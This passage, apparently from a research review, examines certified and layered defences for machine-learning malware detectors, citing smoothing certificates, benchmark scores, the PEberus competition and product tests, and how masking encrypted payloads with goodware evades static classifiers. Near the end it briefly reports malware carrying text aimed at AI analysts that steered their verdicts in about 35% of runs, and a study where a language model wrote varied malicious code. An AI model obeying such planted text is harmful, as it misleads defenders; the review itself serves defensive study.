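Researchers disagree about whether a guarantee of this size is useful. Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of YARA rules on a sample of files and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each, so an attacker could defeat most of those signatures with a change that the Huang team's certificate would cover. Gibert and colleagues reply that current attacks on neural detectors usually change thousands of bytes. When they added 10,000 bytes to 500 malicious files, the detection rate of a MalConv with random deletion fell from 97.8% to 73.8%, while that of the ordinary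 MalConv fell from 94.2% to 85.0%. This kind of smoothing may make a detector easier to attack with changes larger than the guarantee covers.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, April 2026) applies smoothing to the EMBER features. The method divides the features into groups of about 50, sets some groups to zero, adds random noise to some of the remaining features, and combines the predictions for 50 such versions by vote. Accuracy on unaltered files was 99.81%, compared with 99.75% without smoothing. For MalConv, where the noise was added to the numbers that represent each byte, accuracy was 98.33% with smoothing and 98.70% without.

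Their certificate gives a radius

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*ₗ),

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*ₗ a cautious estimate of the majority's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. In their example, 90 of 100 versions vote for malware, *p*ₗ is about 0.78 and *σ* is 0.3, so *R* is about 0.23.

This radius is a distance between lists of features, and it is hard to relate to a number of bytes. Any change to a plain count, such as the number of sections, is at least 1, so it falls outside a radius of 0.23 unless the researchers rescaled that feature.

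A more basic problem with the certificate is that its formula comes from work on images in which noise covers every pixel. Giri and colleagues add noise to only a tenth of the features they keep, and they offer no proof that the formula still holds. A changed feature can therefore appear without noise in most of the versions, and a decision tree that splits exactly at that value could change its answer in all of them. The radius is better understood as a measure of how stable the vote is than as a guarantee.

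The study's conclusions also go further than its attack results support. After a metamorphic tool rewrote instructions, the detection rate was still 99.80% for the ordinary classifier and 99.86% for the smoothed one. The gap widened only when the researchers also added artificial noise to the features, similar to the noise used to train the smoothed classifier.

### Smoothing with separate parts of a file

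Voting over parts needs no randomness. Saha and colleagues divide MalConv's input of two megabytes into equal windows, classify each window on its own, and take the majority. A single continuous stretch of altered bytes can touch only a limited number of windows, at most

Δ = ⌈*p* / *w*⌉ + 1,

where *p* is now the length of the stretch, *w* the length of a window, and the brackets mean rounding up. Each window that flips takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the verdict is safe if malware leads by at least 2Δ votes. With eight windows, 255 kilobytes of altered content can touch two of them. A vote of 6 to 2 survives this, since the worst outcome is a tie, which counts as malware.

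The certified accuracy in the table is the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and for which it can prove that altering the votes of any two neighbouring windows would not change the verdict.

| Windows | Approximate window size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.20% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.30% | 49.17% |
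| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% |

Two small windows cover a shorter stretch than two large ones, so the rising last column does not mean that more windows protect better against the same attack. Clean accuracy falls because a small window is less likely to contain enough evidence for a reliable verdict. The guarantee still covers far more bytes than random deletion does, but for at most about half of the files.

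It does this by assuming that the attacker changes one continuous stretch and leaves everything else in place. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks break this assumption. For example, content inserted near the start pushes the rest of the program into different windows.

Gibert and colleagues solve the problem of shifting content by padding each header and section with zeros to fill a whole number of chunks, with chunk sizes from 512 to 4,096 bytes. Inserted content then forms its own chunks, which add votes for harmlessness but take none away from malware, so malware needs a lead of only Δ. In tests on files of up to one megabyte, MalConv's clean accuracy was 96.06% with 512-byte chunks, compared with 96.96% without smoothing.

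| Size of the change, relative to the file | Certified accuracy, content overwritten | Certified accuracy, content inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 30% | 80.46% | 91.57% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 90% | – | 43.06% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

These are the strongest guarantees for byte-based detectors among these studies. In the test with 10,000 added bytes, detection fell only from 96.8% to 95.8%. The guarantee drops to zero when an attacker can insert enough harmless-looking chunks to tie with the malicious ones. Suppose a program has 200 chunks and the network recognises every one as malicious. Inserting 200 chunks that look harmless produces a tie, and the formula allows for one more affected chunk. If the network recognises only 80% of the program's chunks, the count is 160 malicious to 40 harmless, and the guarantee ends when the inserted content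 reaches about 60% of the program's size.

### Smoothed detectors in EXE-Bench

EXE-Bench includes smoothed versions of four of its networks. The table compares their robustness scores with those of the ordinary networks.

| Network | Ordinary version | Best smoothed version |
|---|---|---|
| BBDNN | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Smoothing helped the two weakest networks a little but made the strongest one, BBDNN, less robust. BBDNN's best smoothed version scored 0.62, and the others scored between 0.45 and 0.61. That best version also did poorly on unaltered files, with an F1 score of 0.67 compared with 0.97 for plain BBDNN. The version that deletes random bytes kept its F1 score, but its speed score implies about three seconds per file, roughly 150 times as long as the plain network.

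Ponte and colleagues suggest that voting is the weak point, because each vote depends on a small part of the file and after an attack many of those parts contain bytes from goodware. This is consistent with how chunk voting works, since enough harmless chunks can outvote any number of malicious ones. If plain BBDNN's score is partly due to its short input window, as they also suspect, the comparison overstates its resistance to an attack on the bytes it does read.

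The smoothed networks faced only transferred attacks, meaning files altered to evade other detectors, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computation. A direct attack would probably lower their scores further. However, the smoothed networks kept their majority vote while the ordinary ones had thresholds set for 1% false positives, so the two groups may differ in how readily they flag any file. Ponte and colleagues did not measure certified accuracy, again because of the computation required. Their attacks changed files far more than any certificate covers, so the result does not contradict the guarantees for smaller changes.

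### Encrypted payloads behind a large mask

Malware that is encrypted and then masked with a lot of goodware content escapes both kinds of guarantee. The monotone guarantee applies only if the modified file keeps all the original features, but encryption removes the strings, imports and instructions that raised the score. Certificates cover overwriting only up to half the file, but encryption rewrites nearly the whole program. Even without encryption, adding goodware content larger than the malware would exceed the certificates' limit for inserted content.

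Monotone detectors might still help if they flag the encrypted form itself. In the worked example, one detector gave +3 to any file with encrypted content, but benign features could outweigh it. If benign features count for zero, the score stays at 3 no matter how much goodware content is added.

The same rule gives 3 to every harmless program with encrypted content, and evidence of a legitimate origin can't lower that score either. Before scoring a file, an operator could check it against a list of known programs' hashes and let it through if it matches. An attacker could not get malware past that list by adding content. But Li, Roundy and colleagues found that most program files exist on only one machine, and the list would miss most of those.

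## Whether fooling a static classifier defeats real protection

Monotone and smoothed detectors still have to classify a file in its stored form, and an encrypted payload gives them little to analyze. Antivirus products can also run a file in a simulated computer, scan the memory of a running program and monitor what it does on the user's machine. The 2022 networks, which missed almost all the masked malware, worked without any of these methods. How much such a failure matters in practice depends on what a product does with a file after its static classifier labels it harmless.

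### One layer among several, or the layer that decides

Proponents of the layered approach argue that a file must still get past the other detectors after fooling one. Microsoft lists more than a dozen engines in an undated description of its Defender antivirus. Small models on the user's machine give a verdict within milliseconds, while other engines unpack files, scan memory or monitor behaviour. The models on Microsoft's servers include monotone ones.

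The opposing argument is that the slower layers only examine files that the faster ones can't classify with certainty. According to Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017), the fastest layers catch the vast majority of malware, and Defender turns to deeper cloud analysis only in the rare cases where the local layers can't reach a definite verdict. In the newer description, too, only suspicious files go to the sandbox. If a classifier is confident that a masked file is harmless, the file may never get a closer look.

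*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar sequence, based on what security companies have published, in which behavioural detection handles only the programs that signatures and static machine learning leave unresolved. The antivirus company that supplied the paper's data recorded a program's behaviour only if no earlier stage had labelled it malicious or harmless. Such a product stops inspecting a program once the static stage has confidently misclassified it.

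The difference between the two views can be put in numbers. Let *e*₁ be the share of malware that gets past the first layer, *e*₂ the share of the remainder that gets past the second, and *e*₃ the share of what then remains that gets past the third. The share that gets past all of them is

*E* = *e*₁ × *e*₂ × *e*₃.

If each of three layers misses 10% of the malware that reaches it, only 0.1% gets through. But the later layers may do worse, because the files that reach them are the ones that were hard to detect. If the second and third layers each miss half, 2.5% gets through. If a "harmless" verdict from the first layer ends the inspection, the later layers never see the files it missed, and 10% gets through.

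Adding layers can also raise the false alarm rate. If an alarm from any layer is enough to block a file, three layers that each flag 1% of benign files will together flag between 1% and 3% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

### How a restored payload becomes visible

An encrypted payload has to be restored before it can run, which gives a defender several chances to see it.

| Method | Where the program runs | What it can reveal | Main limits |
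|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | In a simulated computer, before the user's machine runs it | The restored payload in simulated memory, and the first actions | Limited time, imperfect imitation of Windows |
| Sandbox | In an isolated virtual machine, often on the vendor's servers | Behaviour over a longer period | Delay, cost, malware that recognises the sandbox |
| Memory scanning | On the user's machine | The restored payload in the program's memory | The malware is already running |
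| Behaviour monitoring | On the user's machine | Harmful actions as they happen | Some damage may come before the alarm |

Antivirus scanners used emulation to catch the early polymorphic viruses. If the emulator gets as far as running the small program that restores the payload, the scanner can search the readable malware for known signatures or pass it to a classifier. Microsoft says that Defender's emulator exposes polymorphic malware by examining both its behaviour and the final contents of memory.

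Masking should lose most of its effect at this point. Restoring the payload undoes the encryption, and goodware content that never runs does not appear in a record of the program's behaviour. The Salento payloads also came from a public malware collection, so a memory scan would probably find code that antivirus companies already knew.

Emulating a file takes much longer than extracting its static features. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, a study of a layered detector, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) measured about 8.1 seconds per file for emulation and 0.26 seconds for static feature extraction. At those speeds, one machine would need about 94 days to emulate a million files and three days to extract their static features. The emulator also failed on roughly a fifth of the training programs.

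Sandboxes are slower still, and Kaya and colleagues rule them out for a file that the user wants to open immediately. They also cite estimates that 40 to 80% of malware tries to evade sandboxes. *PackHero* (2025) adds that dynamic analysis is hard to use in commercial antivirus products because the product needs the highest system privileges to run untrusted code, and the virtual machines take up considerable computing power.

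### Behavioural detection on the files that remain

Behavioural classifiers look very accurate in ordinary tests. The three that Kaya and colleagues examined caught about 95% of malware at a 1% false positive rate when trained and tested on sandbox recordings.

The team then tested them on about a million recordings of 26,000 programs from users' real machines. The malware in this collection had got past the antivirus company's defences at the time and infected those machines.

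| Training recordings | Test recordings | Malware caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Users' machines | About 17% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | About 49% |
| Sandbox, with improved training | Users' machines | About 22% |
| Users' machines, with improved training | Users' machines | About 52% |

Part of the drop comes from the choice of files. When the researchers adjusted the mix of test files to resemble what the earlier layers let through, the sandbox-trained classifiers caught about 60%, down from 95%. Most of the remaining drop comes from differences between sandboxes and real machines. Malware that stops early in a sandbox to avoid analysis leaves a short recording, so the classifiers learned to treat short recordings as a sign of malware, a pattern that does not hold on users' machines.

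In the formula above, a detection rate of 49% corresponds to an *e*₃ of 51%, which is discouraging if the last layer is supposed to make up for a static classifier's mistakes. But the study tested learned behavioural models on their own, using malware that one company's product had already missed, so the product's earlier layers had removed the easier cases. Masked copies of well-known malware might be easier to catch, because once restored they behave like the originals.

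### Layered detectors built in the laboratory

Antivirus companies reveal little about how their layers work together, so researchers have built their own layered detectors and measured each part. One of these, *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024), starts with about 2,700 YARA rules, continues with MalConv and a decision-tree classifier that uses the EMBER features, and ends with emulation. It stops at the first alarm, so most malware never reaches the emulator, while harmless programs go through every stage.

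When a file crashes one of the analysis tools, SLIFER passes the file to the next stage, and labels it harmless if no stage can analyse it. The researchers found that this avoids a large rise in false alarms but misses some malware.

SLIFER was more robust than single models against files with added or rewritten content because the attacks had left traces that matched YARA rules, not because of its emulation stage. In some cases, added content even slightly lowered the behavioural model's score, which the researchers attribute to the program's contents moving to different memory addresses. So it is reasonable to expect masking to lose its effect once a program runs, but not entirely safe when a learned model judges the behaviour.

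#### The 2025 study of rules as a filter

A classifier that runs after a set of rules only has to classify the files that the rules neither block nor allow. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) asked in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* whether it should also train only on those files. They used about 2,700 public YARA rules to block known malware and a list of hashes to allow known Windows system files.

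| Files | Malware caught by the rules | Goodware flagged by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training files | 24% | 0.94% |
| Test files from the same collection | 23% | 0.96% |
| Malware collected three months later | 34% | 0.89% |

The layered detector trained its decision trees on only part of the data. At a false positive rate of 1%, it still did about as well as trees trained on all the data when the test files came from the same collection, and it did better on later files.

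The rules' false alarms can't be reduced by raising a threshold, as a classifier's can, because a rule either matches a file or doesn't. In a million files of which 100 are malicious, the rules would catch between 23 and 34 of the malicious files and wrongly flag about 9,000 harmless ones. The goodware they flagged included borderline software and legitimate Python installers.

The researchers also added content from harmless programs to 700 malicious files from each test period and ran the detectors on them. The layered detectors tended to resist this better. Added content does not remove the patterns that a rule already matches, and some of it happened to trigger a rule itself. With larger additions, the layered detectors' detection rate sometimes rose.

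A rule can keep matching the malware's own patterns only if they are readable, so rules written for an unencrypted payload won't match an encrypted copy until it is decrypted.

#### The September 2026 study of the whole system

The 2026 study of a layered detector built on this work with OBELISK, which has three layers: rules, a decision-tree classifier on the EMBER features, and a neural network called Nebula that reads reports from an emulator. To avoid the fixed false alarms, the researchers dropped every rule that had flagged a harmless training file, leaving 236. These rules and the list of known Windows files correctly classified about 13% of the test files with a negligible number of false alarms.

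The study compares 37 versions, which differ mainly in how many files reach the emulator. The standard version emulates every file that the first two layers have not flagged as malware. The others use a cutoff *δ*. The system labels a file harmless if the static classifier gives it a malware score of *δ* or less, and malware if the score is 1 − *δ* or more. Only files with scores in between go to the emulator.

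| | Standard version | Fastest version to train |
|---|---|---|
| Files that reach the emulator | All that earlier layers have not flagged | Those with scores between about 0.037 and 0.963 |
| Emulation reports used for training | 67,611 | 3,373 |
| Average time per file | At least 4 seconds | Roughly a tenth of that |
| Resistance to altered malware | Best in almost all settings | Poor, with almost no help from the last layer |

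The fastest version to train detected about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. Among the versions with a cutoff, detection of ordinary malware fell as more files went to the emulator, because the behavioural network was less accurate than the static classifier. In these versions, the static layer classified about 80% of all test files by itself.

The researchers altered 700 malicious files by adding content that never runs, and counted a file as missed if any of several alterations let it evade detection. In the standard version of the system, the rules stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know the rules and about 25% when the attacker did. In the version that was fastest to train, many altered files got low scores from the static classifier, so the system labelled them harmless without emulating them. The network in the last layer had too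 little training to recognise the altered files that reached it.

This is the best direct evidence for the view that a static classifier can act as a gatekeeper. It also shows that the designer decides how much power the classifier has. The standard version did not let the static classifier clear files, and this delayed nearly every harmless program by seconds.

The Salento results suggest that a byte-image network in this role could keep almost all masked Linux malware from reaching the emulator. VGG16 gave these files an average malware score of about 0.0000025, if its published margin has the usual meaning. The smallest cutoff in OBELISK was 0.0001, so at most about one file in 40 could have scored above it. On Windows the average score was 0.14, and many more files might have gone on to the last layer.

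Ponte and colleagues did not measure packed or obfuscated files separately, although their malware collection includes some. They left out files that the emulator could not process, and they did not attack the behavioural layer. Their robustness figures are therefore probably too high. But they used only one open-source emulator and one behavioural network, and they call the behavioural layer the weakest part of the system. A company with better emulation and more training data might get better results from it.

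### The winning defence in a 2020 competition

In 2020, Microsoft ran a competition in which outside attackers tried to evade several malware defences. Each defence had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, flag at most 1% of benign programs and return a verdict within five seconds. Attackers received 50 malicious programs and could submit altered versions, learning only whether the defence flagged them. The organisers ran the submitted files to check that they still behaved like the originals.

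Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, describe the winning defence, PEberus. It consisted entirely of static checks:

- Simple tests looked for signs of added content, such as data in gaps that are normally empty or an unusually large block at the end of the file.
- Four versions of a decision-tree classifier used different parts of the EMBER features, leaving out those that are easy to change.
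- A monotone classifier counted short byte patterns.
- YARA rules looked for well-known malware families.
- A memory of earlier detections flagged any new file that closely resembled one already labelled malware.

One alarm from any part was enough to flag a file. This makes evasion harder, since a file has to pass every check, but every part's false alarms also count. The team dropped one kind of check that would have remembered harmless files as well, because it might have pushed the false positive rate over 1%.

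PEberus had an evasion rate of 23%, compared with 58% for the second defence and 94% for a baseline with the EMBER features. Attacks that only added content from harmless files never succeeded against it. But one of the five teams got all 50 programs past PEberus by hiding the payload from static analysis.

With only five attackers, the percentages depend heavily on who took part, so the pattern of results is more informative. Several different static checks together handled added content well, as expected from the work on monotone detectors, but failed completely against a payload they could not read. Quiring and colleagues left out dynamic analysis because of the five-second limit, and they recommend adding it.

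### Malware that every scanner missed at first

The competition used 50 programs, while *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) offers a much larger collection of malware that got past real products. It includes 6,315 files, submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, that none of the site's roughly 70 antivirus products flagged at first. At least 30 days later, at least five products without known ties to each other flagged each file, which was the researchers' threshold for labeling it malicious.

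These 6,315 files make up about 0.4% of the malware in the dataset, which contains 1,616,000 other malicious files. Their true share is probably lower, because the researchers collected as many undetected files as they could but only a sample of the ordinary malware.

Joyce and colleagues trained a decision-tree classifier on 2.6 million files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They then replaced the ordinary malware in the test set with the 6,315 files and kept the harmless files.

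| Test | Share of malware in the test | AUC | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| Initially undetected malware | 2% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

The precision-recall score summarises what share of alarms are correct as a detector catches more of the malware, and a perfect detector scores 1. Part of the fall from 0.997 to 0.572 comes from the change in the mix of files between the two tests. A detector that guessed at random would score about 0.5 on the first test and about 0.02 on the second.

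The AUC, which does not depend on the mixture of malicious and harmless files, also dropped clearly. The classifier rated a harmless file as more suspicious than a malicious one in about 0.3% of pairs in the first test and 4.6% in the second, some 15 times as often. It still picked up signs of malware in many files that every scanner had missed, but catching them would mean far more false alarms.

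Classifiers trained on one file format scored 0.85 on initially undetected programs for Microsoft's .NET system but 0.47 on those for 64-bit Windows. New malware families were also harder to detect than ordinary malware. On 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training data, the precision-recall score was 0.90, even though these files made up less than 1% of the test.

The collection suggests that static detectors tend to fail on the same files, which is when layers help least. It does not show why the products missed these files, since the researchers did not sort them by whether they were masked, packed or new. A VirusTotal scan also doesn't show whether an installed product would have stopped the program when it ran. Because the labels depend on later detections, malware that no product ever caught would count as harmless.

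### Tests of products and reports from the field

Commercial products do much better than the laboratory systems. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) evaluated 20 consumer products on 10,000 recent malicious files in March 2026. The testers scanned each file first offline and then online, and ran the files the scans missed. A product failed on a file if it neither prevented nor reversed all the changes the malware made. The table shows the average and four of the products.

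| Product | Caught by scans offline | Caught by scans online | Stopped in the end | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 products | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |

On average, the scans with an internet connection missed 320 of the 10,000 files, but only 21 of those went on to do damage. The protection that acts when a program runs therefore stopped about 93% of the missed files. The figure was about 86% for Trend Micro and 96% for Microsoft.

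These figures are hard to reconcile with the 49% that Kaya and colleagues measured, but the tests differ in important ways. Kaya and colleagues used only malware that had already evaded a product, and tested one learned model at a fixed false positive rate. The products AV-Comparatives tested could combine rules, memory scans and cloud lookups. AV-Comparatives also stopped collecting malware at the beginning of February and tested a month later, which gave the companies time to learn about many of the files. But its test set was harder than average in one respect, because the testers removed some files that every product detected.

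AV-Comparatives reports false alarms as raw counts and does not give the number of clean files in its set, so readers cannot calculate false positive rates. The counts still show that a high detection rate can come with many false alarms. Panda raised the most, and the testers gave several products with good protection a lower award because of their false alarms.

Reports from security companies are also reassuring, though the companies have products to sell. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, examines 405 malware samples connected with AI. Some used AI only as a brand name to attract victims, while others contained code written by a language model. Only 12 had appeared on customers' machines protected by the company's main endpoint product, and about 97% existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. McBroom reports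 that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer, using the same behavioural methods that stop other malware.

The result suggests that malware in public collections can be a poor guide to what people encounter. But the company could count only what its products detected, so a sample that got past every layer would be missing from both the 12 and the list of successful attacks. The samples were also chosen for their connection with AI, not for masking, so they provide little evidence of how common masked files are.

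AI could still make polymorphic malware easier to produce. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, had a commercial language model write 200 versions of a data-stealing program. In half of the cases, they told the model to make each version different from the earlier ones. The versions varied so much that a standard clustering method often could not group them. Yet a single static signature caught every complete program, though some of the separate parts needed two or three.

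The signature worked because the experiment was designed so that the parts always connected to each other in the same way, which may not be true of programs built differently. Hortea and colleagues also derived their signatures from the same programs they then matched, and did not measure false alarms on a collection of benign programs. Their study is good evidence that varied code can keep a fixed core, but weaker evidence that signatures will continue to find one. It covered only static detection, so it doesn't show how the programs would have fared against behavioural checks.

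Attackers also try to deceive products that use language models to analyse files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's Talos group, reports that 84 malware samples carried text aimed at AI analysts. In its tests, the most effective texts steered the outcome in about 35% of runs but always remained detectable.

### Results that would settle the question

The dispute continues mainly because nobody outside the companies can see which layer of a product caught a file. Kaya and colleagues wanted to test a whole sequence of layers but found fewer than 10% of their programs in public sources, too few to run the static stages. AV-Comparatives comes closer to what is needed by separating scanning from run-time protection, but it does not show which files a static classifier had cleared.

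A company could publish results for each layer of its protection without revealing how its detectors work. For each layer, it would report how many malicious and harmless files arrived, how many the layer flagged, how many it cleared without further checks and how many it passed on. The false positive rate should come from the same settings as the detection rate, with packed harmless files counted separately.

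An independent tester could also run products against masked malware, with the same programs in their ordinary form for comparison. If a product's static classifier missed 95% of the masked files but the product still stopped 99% of all the masked files before they did harm, the classifier's failure would matter little, except for the extra load on the slower layers. If the classifier cleared most of the masked files and the later layers never examined them, fooling it would come close to defeating the product.

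The timing of detection would also matter. A scanner that restores the payload in an emulator can block the file before it opens, whereas behaviour monitoring reacts to a program that is already running. AV-Comparatives gives a product full credit if it reverses the malware's changes in time, but this can't recover data that has already been sent elsewhere.

After an infection, investigators often have the file and could check what verdict each layer of protection had given it. If companies published these records for a random sample of infections, including those they discovered months later, the records would show how often a wrong static verdict was the decisive failure. Counts of blocked malware cannot show this because they leave out the files that got through.
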